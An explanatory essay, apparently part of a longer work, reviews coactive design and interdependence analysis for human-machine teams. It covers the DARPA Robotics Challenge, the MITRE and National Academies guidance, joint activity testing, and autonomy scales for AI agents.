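Matthew Johnson's institute later published principles to accompany the table. One is to treat all work as joint work, even if a single machine might end up doing it. Another is to describe the work separately from the team and its strategy. The 2014 table mixes the two because its columns name the team members, so adding a member requires new columns.

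*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, applies the principles in software that runs while a team is working. Its central device is the joint activity graph, which breaks an activity into smaller ones and describes the alternatives open to the team. Formally, each graph has five parts, (J, s, I, O, B):

- J is the set of smaller activities, each of which is also a graph.
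- s is the synthesis function, which combines their results into a result for the whole.
- I and O are the inputs and outputs.
- B is the set of bindings, which record where one activity's output becomes another's input.

Suppose several drones have to find a lost hiker and guide the hiker to a road. The task "find the hiker" consists of searching the north and south sides of a valley, and its synthesis function counts it as done if either search succeeds. A binding passes the hiker's location to the task "guide the hiker". The software can therefore work out which drone needs which information. When the northern drone finds the hiker, the southern drone can stop searching, and whichever drone will guide the hiker needs the location. In the 2014 method, a designer would have to anticipate these messages.

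The graph describes the work without specifying which drone does what. A separate program, the engine, tracks the team, the task assignments and their progress during the mission. If the southern drone crashes, the graph stays the same and another drone can take over the search.

*Interdependence design principles in practice* also classifies interdependence by its source, such as shared information, shared resources, task structure or team organisation. Two people lifting a sofa need a signal to lift together, while two people sharing a hammer need only notice when it is free. Both cases might get the same colour in the 2014 table, although they need different mechanisms.

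The institute demonstrated the graphs in Capture the Flag, using mixed teams of drones and ground robots. The robots could use information in the graphs to adapt to changes in the task, the surroundings or the team. This supports the claim that the formalism can run in a fast-moving setting, but the developers ran the demonstration themselves and used only one game.

Other changes concern what the ratings cover. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) note that Johnson and Bradshaw added trust to the table in 2021, but only trust in the performer. ITA rates competence, willingness and external factors for both performers and supporters. Someone may be willing to carry a light box alone but not with a robot, yet welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. External factors include permissions. A robot might be physically able to hold a gun, but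 its designers may want to prohibit it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their table in two interviews, each with a pair of participants, and a focus group of five experts, using a search-and-rescue scenario. They concluded that the table could help people make decisions and explain them to teammates, but found a trade-off between its usefulness and the effort it takes. The evaluation collected nine people's opinions and did not compare teams designed with and without the table. Catholijn Jonker co-wrote both this study and the 2014 article, so this was not a fully independent test.

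### What the ratings rest on

Johnson and colleagues do not specify how a designer should choose a colour. They define yellow as less than complete reliability, which covers both a robot that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 55% of the time. Taken literally, the definition would cover nearly every machine and person, so the designer has to decide how much unreliability matters.

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, use a modified version that turns the colours into scores, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each team member. They applied it to four simulated agents in a maze and acknowledge that the scores reflect their assumptions about what the agents can do. These are the performers' scores:

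| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Adding up the colours discards the information about particular pairs that the table was designed to provide. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but only the collector can gather tokens, and the neutral agent is much better at helping. A designer who treated them as interchangeable could end up with a team that gathered nothing. Supporters' totals are even harder to interpret, because a green supporter, whose help only saves time, scores 3, while an orange one, whose help the team needs, scores 1.

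Baber and colleagues also remark that coactive design in a sense follows the Fitts list, since it rates people and machines on each function to suggest who should perform it. Both do rely on somebody's judgement of who is good at what. But Fitts compared people and machines in general, while the table rates particular parties in a particular situation. It also shows who could help, which Baber and colleagues count as its advantage. A Fitts list would only assign the job of judging the obstacle to the person, whereas the table leads to the picture, the question and the robot's duty to ask.

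If the ratings depend on judgement, different analysts might produce different tables for the same system. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, though one would be fairly easy to run. Several analysts could each fill in a table for the same robot, then compare how they divided the task, which colours they chose and, most importantly, which requirements they derived. Disagreement about colours would matter little if they all still concluded that the operator needed a picture. Jamieson and Skraaning could not reproduce experts' ratings of automation in nuclear scenarios, so supporters of interdependence analysis cannot assume that their own ratings would be easier to reproduce.

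Designers could also check a table against what people and machines actually do. In *Who Is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured how much partners' actions depended on each other in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They paired advanced AI agents with human players and with models of human players. The agents scored well, but interdependence was consistently low, and a pair's score did not necessarily reflect how well it worked as a team. The study did not test interdependence analysis, but its approach could show whether a relationship that a designer planned for ever occurs in use.

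### Unforeseen tasks and the cost of coordination

The analysis starts from a known task and an anticipated situation, so a designer cannot rate anyone on an unforeseen subtask. For example, if the obstacle robot meets a flooded road and the table has no row for judging water depth, the table does not show who could do it.

This is a limitation of any analysis done in advance, but the table handles it better than a fixed allocation of tasks because it records who else could do each subtask, information that Naikar thought levels omitted. Johnson and colleagues advise supporting more than one alternative if neither party is completely reliable, so that the team has a fallback. If an operator can take over a robot's steering, for example, the robot may get through a situation its designers never considered. The joint activity graph leaves more choices open until the mission, but people still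 have to write it beforehand.

Coordination cost is a more serious omission. The 2014 article discusses most of the ten challenges, but Johnson and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not directly address the tenth, controlling the costs of joint activity. They add that the analysis helps designers focus their effort where it is most likely to be useful.

The colours alone are a poor guide to where help is worthwhile. Suppose a wrong judgement about an obstacle loses the robot ten minutes, while asking the operator takes thirty seconds and always gets the right answer. A robot that is right 95% of the time loses an average of thirty seconds per obstacle by deciding for itself, so asking about every obstacle gains nothing. A robot that is right 60% of the time loses an average of four minutes, so asking saves three and a half minutes per obstacle. Both robots are yellow, as is the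 operator in both cases. For each yellow or green pair, a designer could fix this by estimating how much time the help takes and how much is lost without it.

Filling in the table also takes effort. Each subtask needs four ratings with two parties and 25 with five, because each party takes a turn as performer while the others support. A task with twenty subtasks and five parties would need 500 ratings. Many would be obvious or irrelevant, but someone would still have to identify those.

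### Rating AI agents in advance

Research on AI agents has used coactive design mainly as a principle. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper, adopts it as a basis for teamwork between people and agents, but describes putting it into practice as a complex challenge that requires sophisticated models of shared context and real-time coordination. There appears to be no published interdependence analysis table for an agent built on a language model.

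Such a table would be hard to fill in for a coding agent. The designer of a lifting robot can measure the load it can bear, but a coding agent might fix one bug and fail on another that looks just as easy, and a new version of the underlying model could change the results. A cautious analyst would probably colour almost every cell yellow for both the agent and the person. The table would then show, correctly, that each could help the other with everything, but this would not help a designer decide what to build first.

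The designer could first measure the agent on a sample of the real work. Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo (2026) describe doing something like this at Google in *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection*. Each run of an internal survey there produced about 10,000 written comments. The researchers defined labels for the topics in the comments and labelled 100 examples themselves. A language model labelled the next 900, and the researchers checked every one. They let the model label comments in bulk only after this check, with a clue and its reasoning for each label.

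Zhou and colleagues present their problem as one of interdependence, but they take the idea from social psychology rather than from the table, and they still choose a level of automation for each stage of the work. They base this choice on how much damage a mistake would do and how hard the AI's output is to check. The model labelled comments at somewhere between levels 7 and 10, because individual mistakes did little harm and people could easily compare a label with its comment. For the final themes, it only made suggestions, at level 4. The difficulty of checking output is part of the coordination effort that the 2014 table leaves out. Zhou and colleagues report no measurements of the time saved or the quality of the final analysis.

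They report one failure that interdependence analysis might have caught. When a code was ambiguous, the model had trouble applying it but did not alert anyone, so the researchers missed a sign that their codes needed work. They would like a future version to report consistently low confidence and ask whether to create new codes. A table listing the researcher as performer of "define the codes" and the model as supporter would have prompted the designers to ask how the model could help with that stage.

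For this to work, the model has to detect when it is struggling, as Fong's robot did when it asked about an obstacle. The models that Shaikh and colleagues tested on opening requests almost never asked a question when one was needed. An analyst would have to colour such a model orange or red for recognising its own uncertainty. The designer could not then rely on it to ask for help and would need another trigger, such as a person checking a random sample of its work or a second program that flags doubtful cases.

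## Coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was the best-known test of coactive design. The US military's research agency ran the contest to develop robots for places too dangerous for people, such as the Fukushima nuclear plant after its accident. It had three stages: a simulated contest in June 2013, the Trials with physical robots that December, and the Finals in June 2015. Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, IHMC, based its entry on coactive design and competed against other teams that had the same robot and the same deadline.

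### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

In the simulated contest, each team controlled a virtual Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In the three tasks, the robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris; get into a car, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out again; and pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. DARPA set five versions of each task and kept the details secret. A team had 30 minutes for each run and could score up to four points per run, so the maximum total was 60.

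The operators worked remotely and could see the scene only through the robot's sensors. DARPA delayed the connection by at least 500 milliseconds and limited how much data the teams could send, with the stated purpose of encouraging autonomous robots.

According to Johnson and colleagues, 26 teams from eight countries qualified. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) reports 22 teams, perhaps because some qualifiers did not compete. These are the top five teams. A higher bandwidth score means the team sent less data, and a higher time score means it worked faster.

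| Team | Points | Falls | Bandwidth score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| MIT | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |
| NASA JPL, UC Santa Barbara and Caltech | 29 | 22 | 98 | 13,209 |

IHMC won by 13 points, although it was not the fastest team and did not use the least data. It had decided to accept a lower bandwidth score to keep the operator involved. It also fell as often as WPI did. Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to recovering from trouble rather than avoiding it. In one walking run, the robot fell on the hills, got up and still earned all four points.

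IHMC scored 20 out of 20 for walking, 19 for the hose and 13 for driving. Most of the points it lost in driving came from two early runs, in which the robot had trouble with the car and scored one point each time. The team had written software for autonomous driving but ran out of time to finish it, so the operator steered with the arrow keys.

### Picking up the hose

Johnson and colleagues use the first part of the hose task to show what their analysis table contributed. The team rated the robot and the operator on each subtask, then decided what to build. The main cases were:

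| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not | Could do it easily | Had the operator mark its position |
| Carry out the footsteps | Had to do it alone | Could not help with balance because of the delay | Worked hard on the walking software |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Supported both, and let each help the other |
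| Check the grip | Could not | Could, with a good enough view | Built a view of the scene from any angle |

The team didn't write software to recognise the hose because they thought a person would always be more reliable. The operator dragged a virtual hose to the right place in a 3D model of the scene, and the software used it to plan where the robot should stand and how the hand should move. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted over time, which made the virtual hose slide away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see this error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back, which happened 34 times during the hose runs.

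Checking the grip was harder because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera. The operator could look at the 3D model from any direction and changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per run.

The robot could not check its own grip, so the team had replaced plain replays of a successful grasp with scripts that the operator could check and correct step by step. The team used 50 scripts in the five hose runs, or ten per run. Half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by retrying, adjusting or using another approach.

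Without recovery, the team would probably have completed few runs. The scripts worked 84% of the time. If that rate applied to each script and failures were independent, all ten scripts in a run would work about 17% of the time (0.84 to the tenth power). This rough estimate may be too high, because the 84% includes scripts that the operator had corrected. On the other hand, a team that planned to rely on automatic scripts would presumably have spent longer making them reliable.

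The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned green or red to show whether the robot could reach a position. For the other 1%, the operator controlled the arm's joints individually. Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five runs without joint control.

How often the operator uses a control is a poor measure of its value. If a run takes 100 arm commands and one of them can be given only at joint level, removing joint-level control affects 1% of the commands but ends the run. Joint-level control would have been impractical as the main method, though. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, doing all the tasks in the Finals that way would have taken hours.

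The same kind of fallback helped the team while driving. The car went off the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The jolt had moved the robot out of position, so the automatic method for selecting reverse failed. The operator could see what was wrong and selected reverse another way.

### The Trials

In the Trials in Florida, 16 teams attempted eight tasks, including opening doors, climbing a ladder, clearing debris and cutting a hole in a wall. The operators' connection to their robots alternated between a good state, with a 0.1-second delay, and a bad state, with a one-second delay and a tenth of the bandwidth.

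The Japanese team SCHAFT won with 27 of 32 points, and IHMC came second with 20, according to Wikipedia's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. IHMC had decided early not to attempt driving, and got no points for the ladder, which it had never practised. SCHAFT got full marks for the ladder, partly because of its robot's build. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that robots able to walk with their knees pointing backwards did very well on the ladder, while Atlas, which could not, had a lot of trouble.

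Moving from simulation to hardware also exposed a weakness in the interface. The virtual arm was useful only if the model on the screen matched the real robot. At first, the sensors in the real arm's joints were poorly calibrated, so the hand was not quite where the screen showed it. The laser also produced false points behind the edges of objects, which made it hard to judge where to put a hand behind a valve.

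IHMC recalibrated the arm and gave the operator more information, including a way to compare the arm's position according to the joint sensors with its position according to the laser. A preview based on bad sensor data can be worse than none, because the operator has no reason to doubt it.

The team's robot fell during the valve task for a simpler reason. The operators knew that its right knee was weak and tended to give way when bent under load. After the robot turned a valve in a squat, they forgot to make it stand up before it walked, and the knee collapsed.

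### The Finals

At the Finals in California, 23 teams each had two attempts, on successive days, to complete eight tasks within an hour. IHMC's robot scored seven points on the first day but fell twice. On the second day it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which earned second place and a million dollars. KAIST, a South Korean university, won with a robot that could roll on wheels as well as walk.

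The first fall happened as the robot stepped down from a cinder block. Atlas's ankles could not bend far enough for a big step forwards and down, so the operators normally made the robot lean forwards and stand taller first. They did not realise that this step needed the adjustment. The second fall, on the stairs, happened because the team was rushing, the stair-climbing code contained a bug, and the robot was swaying, probably from damage in the first fall.

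In terms of the analysis table, the first fall was a missed chance for the robot to support the operator. Choosing the walking settings was the operator's job, but the robot's software had the information to work out that the ankle would reach its limit, and a warning before the step could have prevented the fall. The interface for IHMC's simulated robot had a similar feature. It coloured each planned footstep by how risky it looked, based on its slope and its distance from the previous one.

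IHMC also relied on a co-pilot to prevent such mistakes. The co-pilot kept a checklist based on errors from practice runs and called out reminders, while two more people planned the run. IHMC reports that its data on the co-pilot showed this arrangement can prevent many failures, but it gives no figures. The 2014 article described a "human-machine team" of one operator and one robot, but by then the team had four people and a robot.

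### Operator errors across the teams

Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong in the Finals. All of the top six reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the main problem, but concluded that the operators were responsible for both the good performance and many of the failures. Bugs also caused falls or other problems for IHMC, MIT and Atkeson's own team, even after extensive testing.

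Operators' haste seems to have contributed to the errors. WPI-CMU, Atkeson's joint team from WPI and Carnegie Mellon University, focused on scoring points and ignored the clock, finishing its first run about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. Carnegie Mellon's other team tried to be fast, and its tracked robot fell even though its builders had expected it to be very stable. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that WPI-CMU scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days and was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or physical help from its crew. IHMC scored 15 but had two falls and a reset. It went more slowly on the second day, when it completed the course.

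WPI-CMU also had software that froze the robot when it estimated that the robot was about to push itself over, which gave the operator time to step in. Atkeson and colleagues credit this software with preventing several falls in practice and in the contest. Unlike the Comair autopilot, the robot signalled trouble early enough for a person to act. Atkeson and colleagues do not mention coactive design, so engineers can evidently arrive at this kind of support without it.

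Atkeson and colleagues also disagree with IHMC about operator interfaces. They want to minimise both the information displayed and the number of options, and suggest that the ideal might be a green button for "go" and a larger red one for "stop". IHMC's experience with joint-level control is evidence against going that far. Atkeson and colleagues themselves report that operators on many teams wanted to control their robots at several levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. One compromise would be to hide rarely used controls until the operator asks for them, though the operator may then forget how to use them.

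### Explaining IHMC's success

Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, note that the team came first or second in all three stages. Better hardware cannot explain its lead over the other Atlas teams. Every team had the same robot in the simulation. Seven of the 16 teams in the Trials used an Atlas, according to *Communications of the ACM*. IHMC finished ahead of the other Atlas teams in both the Trials and the Finals. This comparison makes the result more informative than a demonstration in the developers' own laboratory.

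But there was no control group, and the three results are not independent, since the same institute built on the same software each time. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from the IHMC team itself. IHMC differed from the other Atlas teams in at least two ways besides its design method.

IHMC had worked on walking robots before the contest and got full marks for walking in the simulation. Johnson and colleagues attribute the work on walking partly to their analysis, which showed that the operator could not help with balance. According to the 2017 report, however, the team tackled walking first because it was already good at it and had the tools. The analysis may therefore have confirmed a decision the team would have made anyway. Johnson and colleagues give only total scores for the other teams, so it is not possible to tell how much of the 13-point margin came from walking.

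The team also relied on practice. In 2013, anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but they had to get full marks on a task reliably over many runs and qualify again whenever the software changed. The team built extra courses with stickier mud and steeper hills, and moved the spigot to the other side of the table. In the weeks before the Finals, the operators practised several times a day. Boston Engineering (2022), whose researchers observed teams at both the Trials and the Finals, reports that success depended on technique, training, simulating actions before executing them, and combining data from several sensors.

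The last two factors resemble the virtual arm and the 3D model that IHMC built to meet its requirements, so the outside observers partly support its choices. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, also found that teams performed better if they balanced the abilities of the operator and the robot and combined sensor data from different viewpoints. This evidence is a correlation across teams that differed in many other ways. It also concerns the features of the finished systems, not how the designers arrived at them.

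Many teams had similar features. Atkeson and colleagues found surprisingly little difference in the use of autonomy, especially among the top Atlas teams. Operators typically pointed out objects, the software planned the steps and kept the robot balanced, and people could correct the plan. No robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with IHMC's mechanisms without coactive design. But they claim that the method makes such results repeatable, which one team's success cannot establish, and that it gives designers criteria for judging them.

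Keeping people involved was not enough either. TRACLabs kept its operator in the loop "as much as possible", and came fourth in the simulation, sixth in the Trials and ninth in the Finals. It may have supported the operator less well than IHMC did, or had weaker walking software. A fairer test of the method would need several teams with the same walking software and equally practised operators, with only some teams using interdependence analysis to design the rest of their systems.

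The strongest argument for coactive design is probably that it saved development time. The teams had nine months to prepare for the simulation, and IHMC spent none of that time on automatic hose recognition. It also decided against automatic obstacle avoidance, which it expected to be fragile. An engineer trying to maximise the robot's autonomy would have had reason to attempt both.

### After the contest

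In November 2014, Johnson, Bradshaw, Woods and two colleagues published "Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork", whose title refers back to their earlier article on seven deadly myths. Its examples come from the Robotics Challenge, so it is not a separate test of coactive design. The group also taught the method in talks to NASA and the US Marine Corps and in a five-day workshop for a defence laboratory in Singapore. IHMC does not report what the participants later designed.

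In a year of further research after the Finals, the institute applied the method to its own robot again, programming Atlas to find balls on the floor, walk to them and pick them up without help. Every such behaviour included what the institute called a coactive layer, which showed the operator the robot's current and planned actions. If the operator noticed a misplaced footstep, they could pause the robot, move the footstep and let the robot continue. If they could already see an object the robot was searching for, they could tell it where to look.

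IHMC says the layer increased operators' trust, speed and reliability, but it gives no measurements and did not compare the behaviour with and without the layer. NASA used the walking software on its Valkyrie robot to help teams in a later contest, the Space Robotics Challenge.

IHMC's stated long-term goal was for the robot to complete all the Robotics Challenge tasks fairly reliably by itself. The institute also wanted operators to keep the power to intervene, so this goal was less of a departure from coactive design than it may seem.

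## Later use in human-machine teaming and AI agents

By 2018, four years after the main article on coactive design, guidance for engineers building US military systems used observability, predictability and directability as headings. Interdependence analysis had much less influence on that guidance. Autonomy levels remained in use, sometimes in the same document as the critics' terms.

### The MITRE guide

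Walker, Dominguez and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, complained that the military was not systematically using research on human-automation interaction when it bought new systems. They rewrote the research as requirements, the statements in purchase contracts of what a system "shall" do.

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) builds a full procedure around these requirements and sorts them into ten themes. Five appear in the theory of joint activity: observability, predictability, directability, common ground and directing attention. The others are adaptability, exploring possible solutions, calibrated trust (knowing when to rely on the machine), presenting information, and the design process itself. Most requirements come with a source, such as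 the ten challenges, Christoffersen and Woods, an early paper on coactive design, or a 2013 paper by Joseph Lyons on transparency between people and robots.

| Theme | A requirement, paraphrased | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The machine shows how its activities may develop | Christoffersen and Woods |
| Predictability | The machine anticipates what its human teammates will do, so that each side can predict the other | The ten challenges |
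| Common ground | People and machines can negotiate local goals within a wider one | The ten challenges |
| Design process | The designer grasps the interdependencies within the team | Johnson and colleagues |
| Directability | The operator can switch between levels of automation to change the division of labour | Lyons |

Engineers are meant to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, and ask questions such as when the system last confused them. They then sort the answers by theme and write requirements for their own system, rather than adopting the whole list. Users can later rate the system high, medium or low on each capability and pick the three that matter most for the job.

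In July 2017, experts evaluated Advanced IMPACT, software for directing several unmanned vehicles. They could see a progress bar and a description of what the software was working on. But when the software started a manoeuvre by itself, it only added the manoeuvre to the list of active ones, and the user had to find out why it had started. A designer can act on that finding, but would learn from an autonomy level only that the software sometimes acts first.

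In the MITRE guide, McDermott and colleagues keep the critics' vocabulary but very little of their method. Johnson and colleagues derived the obstacle robot's picture and question from ratings of who could judge an obstacle. McDermott and colleagues only advise designers to understand the interdependencies, which leaves designers with less guidance when requirements conflict. For example, the machine must always behave as the operator expects, but it must also change its actions as the demands on the operator change. McDermott and colleagues admit that their requirements may contradict each other, and explain that no single system needs all of them. But a search robot could easily need both of these.

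The requirement to switch between levels is a requirement for adjustable autonomy. McDermott and colleagues mark it as particularly relevant to robotics, where Johnson and Bradshaw developed their alternative.

### The National Academies report

The Air Force Research Laboratory also sponsored the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), in which a committee reviewed the field and set 57 research objectives. Endsley, who defends levels, chaired the committee. Its members included Miller and Cummings, who had both expressed doubts about levels as a basis for design.

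The committee's view of teamwork is close to the critics' position. It treats interdependence as part of what makes a group a team, and agrees with Johnson that more capable machines need more coordination. According to a review of the report, *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, the committee cites the 2014 coactive design article when it explains interdependence. It describes Johnson's methods for comparing ways of dividing work as promising. It wants researchers to develop measures of how well an AI system helps manage the dependencies between itself and its teammates, because research programmes that focus on the AI's individual performance generally overlook what it has to do as part of a team.

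The committee qualifies the value of observability, noting that transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the machine. An operator supervising three drones might have an excellent display of the failing one but be looking at another.

It also proposes an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which an AI system does less than people expected of it. If a company advertises a coding agent for any bug and it falls short on 40 of 100, its over-promise rate is 40%. If the company advertises it only for a simpler kind of bug and it falls short on 2 of 40, the rate is 5%. The agent has not improved, but its users can plan around it much better, which is what the critics mean by predictability.

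The committee sided with Endsley and Kaber on levels of automation and declared that they had refuted the critics' claims. The table lists the committee's four arguments.

| The committee's argument | How well it answers the critics |
|---|---|
| Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by showing how people and machines can share a function | Well, provided that people name the function |
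| Levels offer a systematic way to determine the effects of automation on awareness, workload and performance | Partly, because the pooled experiments show a pattern but studies of professionals mostly do not |
| Levels can change while a system is running | Partly, because this meets the complaint about fixed roles, but the critics object to adjustable autonomy as well |
| Designers cannot avoid decisions about levels when they introduce automation | Poorly, because designers have to decide who does what but do not need an ordered scale to do it |

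"Refuted" is therefore too strong, and other parts of the National Academies report make the word harder to defend. The committee asks for models that predict how human-AI teams will perform in routine work and in failures, because existing models only describe the relevant factors. Such models would be needed less if levels already predicted performance well. The committee also accepts that intermediate levels usually do too little to help people who have lost track of what the automation is doing.

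### Joint activity testing

The National Academies committee, citing Woods, wanted engineers to test human-AI teams in abnormal situations beyond what the AI can handle. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) at Ohio State University, where Woods taught, has developed a way to do this. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo explain that testers measure how well people and the machine perform together as the work gets harder, in order to estimate how the team would cope with untested cases.

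Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that help nurses spot patients who are getting worse. It prepares cases at three levels of difficulty and records how often the nurses judge correctly with each program.

| | Easy cases | Moderate cases | Hard cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses with program A | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Nurses with program B | 98% | 95% | 62% | 85% |

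The programs look equally good on average, but as cases get harder, the nurses' results decline slowly with program A and collapse with program B. A hospital can therefore expect slightly worse results with A on cases harder than any in the test, while with B it has good reason to fear the next step up in difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for potential licensees, calls this collapse brittleness and warns that tests of separate components fail to anticipate it.

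The method follows cognitive systems engineering in scoring the people and the machine as one unit. It doesn't depend on any scale of autonomy, so a hospital could compare a program that only gives warnings with one that orders tests by itself. But the testers have to be able to rank cases by difficulty. A case that is hard for a nurse may be easy for the software, and Jamieson and Skraaning's failure to reproduce experts' ratings of nuclear scenarios shows how unreliable such judgements can be. The estimates for untested cases also assume that new difficulties will resemble those already tested.

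According to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*, the laboratory had applied the method in four domains by October 2021, and its projects include healthcare and intelligence analysis. The practice does not seem to have become widespread. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) wrote in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing had focused on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits in with its operators.

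### Human-AI teams against the better partner alone

A good human-machine team should do better than either the person or the machine alone. This test is demanding because a team can outperform the person and still do worse than the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied it to 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results were better in tasks where people outperformed the AI, and in creating content.

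A team can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person alone would get 80. The person sees the AI's answers and overrules 15, correcting five wrong answers but spoiling ten right ones. The team gets 90 + 5 − 10 = 85, more than the person alone but fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person would have to overrule more wrong answers than right ones, which requires telling them apart. That is probably easier for someone who is better at the task than the AI, which would explain why those combinations did better.

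The National Academies committee had anticipated something like this. It judged that human-AI teams would not outperform people or AI alone unless people could understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. Most of these conditions are close to observability, predictability and directability. An average across 106 experiments cannot show whether teams that met the conditions did better. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that a team will help, but not against designing one carefully.

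The experiments behind the result also predate the coding agents that people now leave to work for many minutes at a time. They came from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract that The Living Library reprints.

Newer work on agents gives more encouraging but narrower results. The Magentic-UI agent did much better with help from a simulated user who had notes on each question, but that user might have done at least as well alone. The pairs in the cooking game scored well with very little interdependence, so we can learn little from their scores about the value of teamwork. To find out whether programmers and a coding agent work better together, an experimenter would need to give the same tasks to programmers alone, the agent alone and both together, and score the finished code in the same way.

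### Where levels survived

Researchers who study human-machine teams still use autonomy to decide what belongs in their field. O'Neill recalls in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that there were no common criteria for a human-autonomy team, so he and his co-authors set some for a review. Studies had to be empirical, and the machine had to govern and direct itself to some degree, have its own role, and work interdependently with people towards a shared goal. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) report in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that 76 articles met the criteria.

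The reviewers' definition requires a machine teammate to be both interdependent with people and autonomous. Critics of autonomy levels would welcome the first requirement but question the second, because a minimum degree of self-direction works like a cut-off on a scale. A machine that gives excellent help only when asked might not qualify, however much its user depends on it. The reviewers also concluded that research needs to identify the mechanisms that link a team's inputs, such as its members and training, to its outcomes. Coactive design attempts to describe such mechanisms.

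The best-known surviving scale is SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but the driver has to supervise throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. At level 4 it drives under such conditions without relying on a person to take over, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

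The standard avoids some of the faults of the 1978 scale. It specifies who has to watch the road at each level, which matters to anyone assigning responsibility after a crash. It also requires manufacturers to state the conditions in which a feature works, which largely answers the critics' objection about context. But it still has the problem Bainbridge described at level 3, where a person who has stopped paying attention may suddenly have to drive. The level doesn't specify how much warning the car gives or what it shows the driver, and those details could decide whether the handover succeeds.

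### Grading AI agents by the user's role

Developers and researchers have since proposed several scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) groups them by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scale on the user's role and define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

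| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request or offers suggestions | Plans and controls all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for preferences and advice | Requests changes or pauses the agent, but may not be able to take over |
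| 4 | Approver | Asks only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs consent | Approves or refuses, and supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything by itself | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent can still check with its user before every step. This is the old distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and their scale is mainly about the latter. They also raise questions that the critics would recognise, such as when an agent should consult its user and how to keep users from approving actions without reviewing them.

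Coding agents can be used to test whether the autonomy levels are correctly ordered. Suppose two agents each convert a website's login system to a new software library, working alone and asking for consent only before the new version goes live. The first shows each change as it makes it, and the programmer can pause it, edit its code or take over. The second shows nothing until the end, when the programmer can only approve or refuse.

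Both agents are at level 4 if judged by what they ask for, but the open agent belongs at level 2 if judged by what the programmer can do. On this scale, the user loses control as the agent needs less help, but the two can vary separately. Experienced users of Claude Code don't fit a single role either, since they often approve everything automatically and also interrupt more. The 1978 scale had a similar fault, since it ranked a machine higher for telling its operator less.

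The levels do form an order if they describe only how much the agent asks of its user. A level 3 agent contacts the user about everything that would stop a level 4 agent, and also asks for advice. Designers could keep this order and describe the user's means of control separately.

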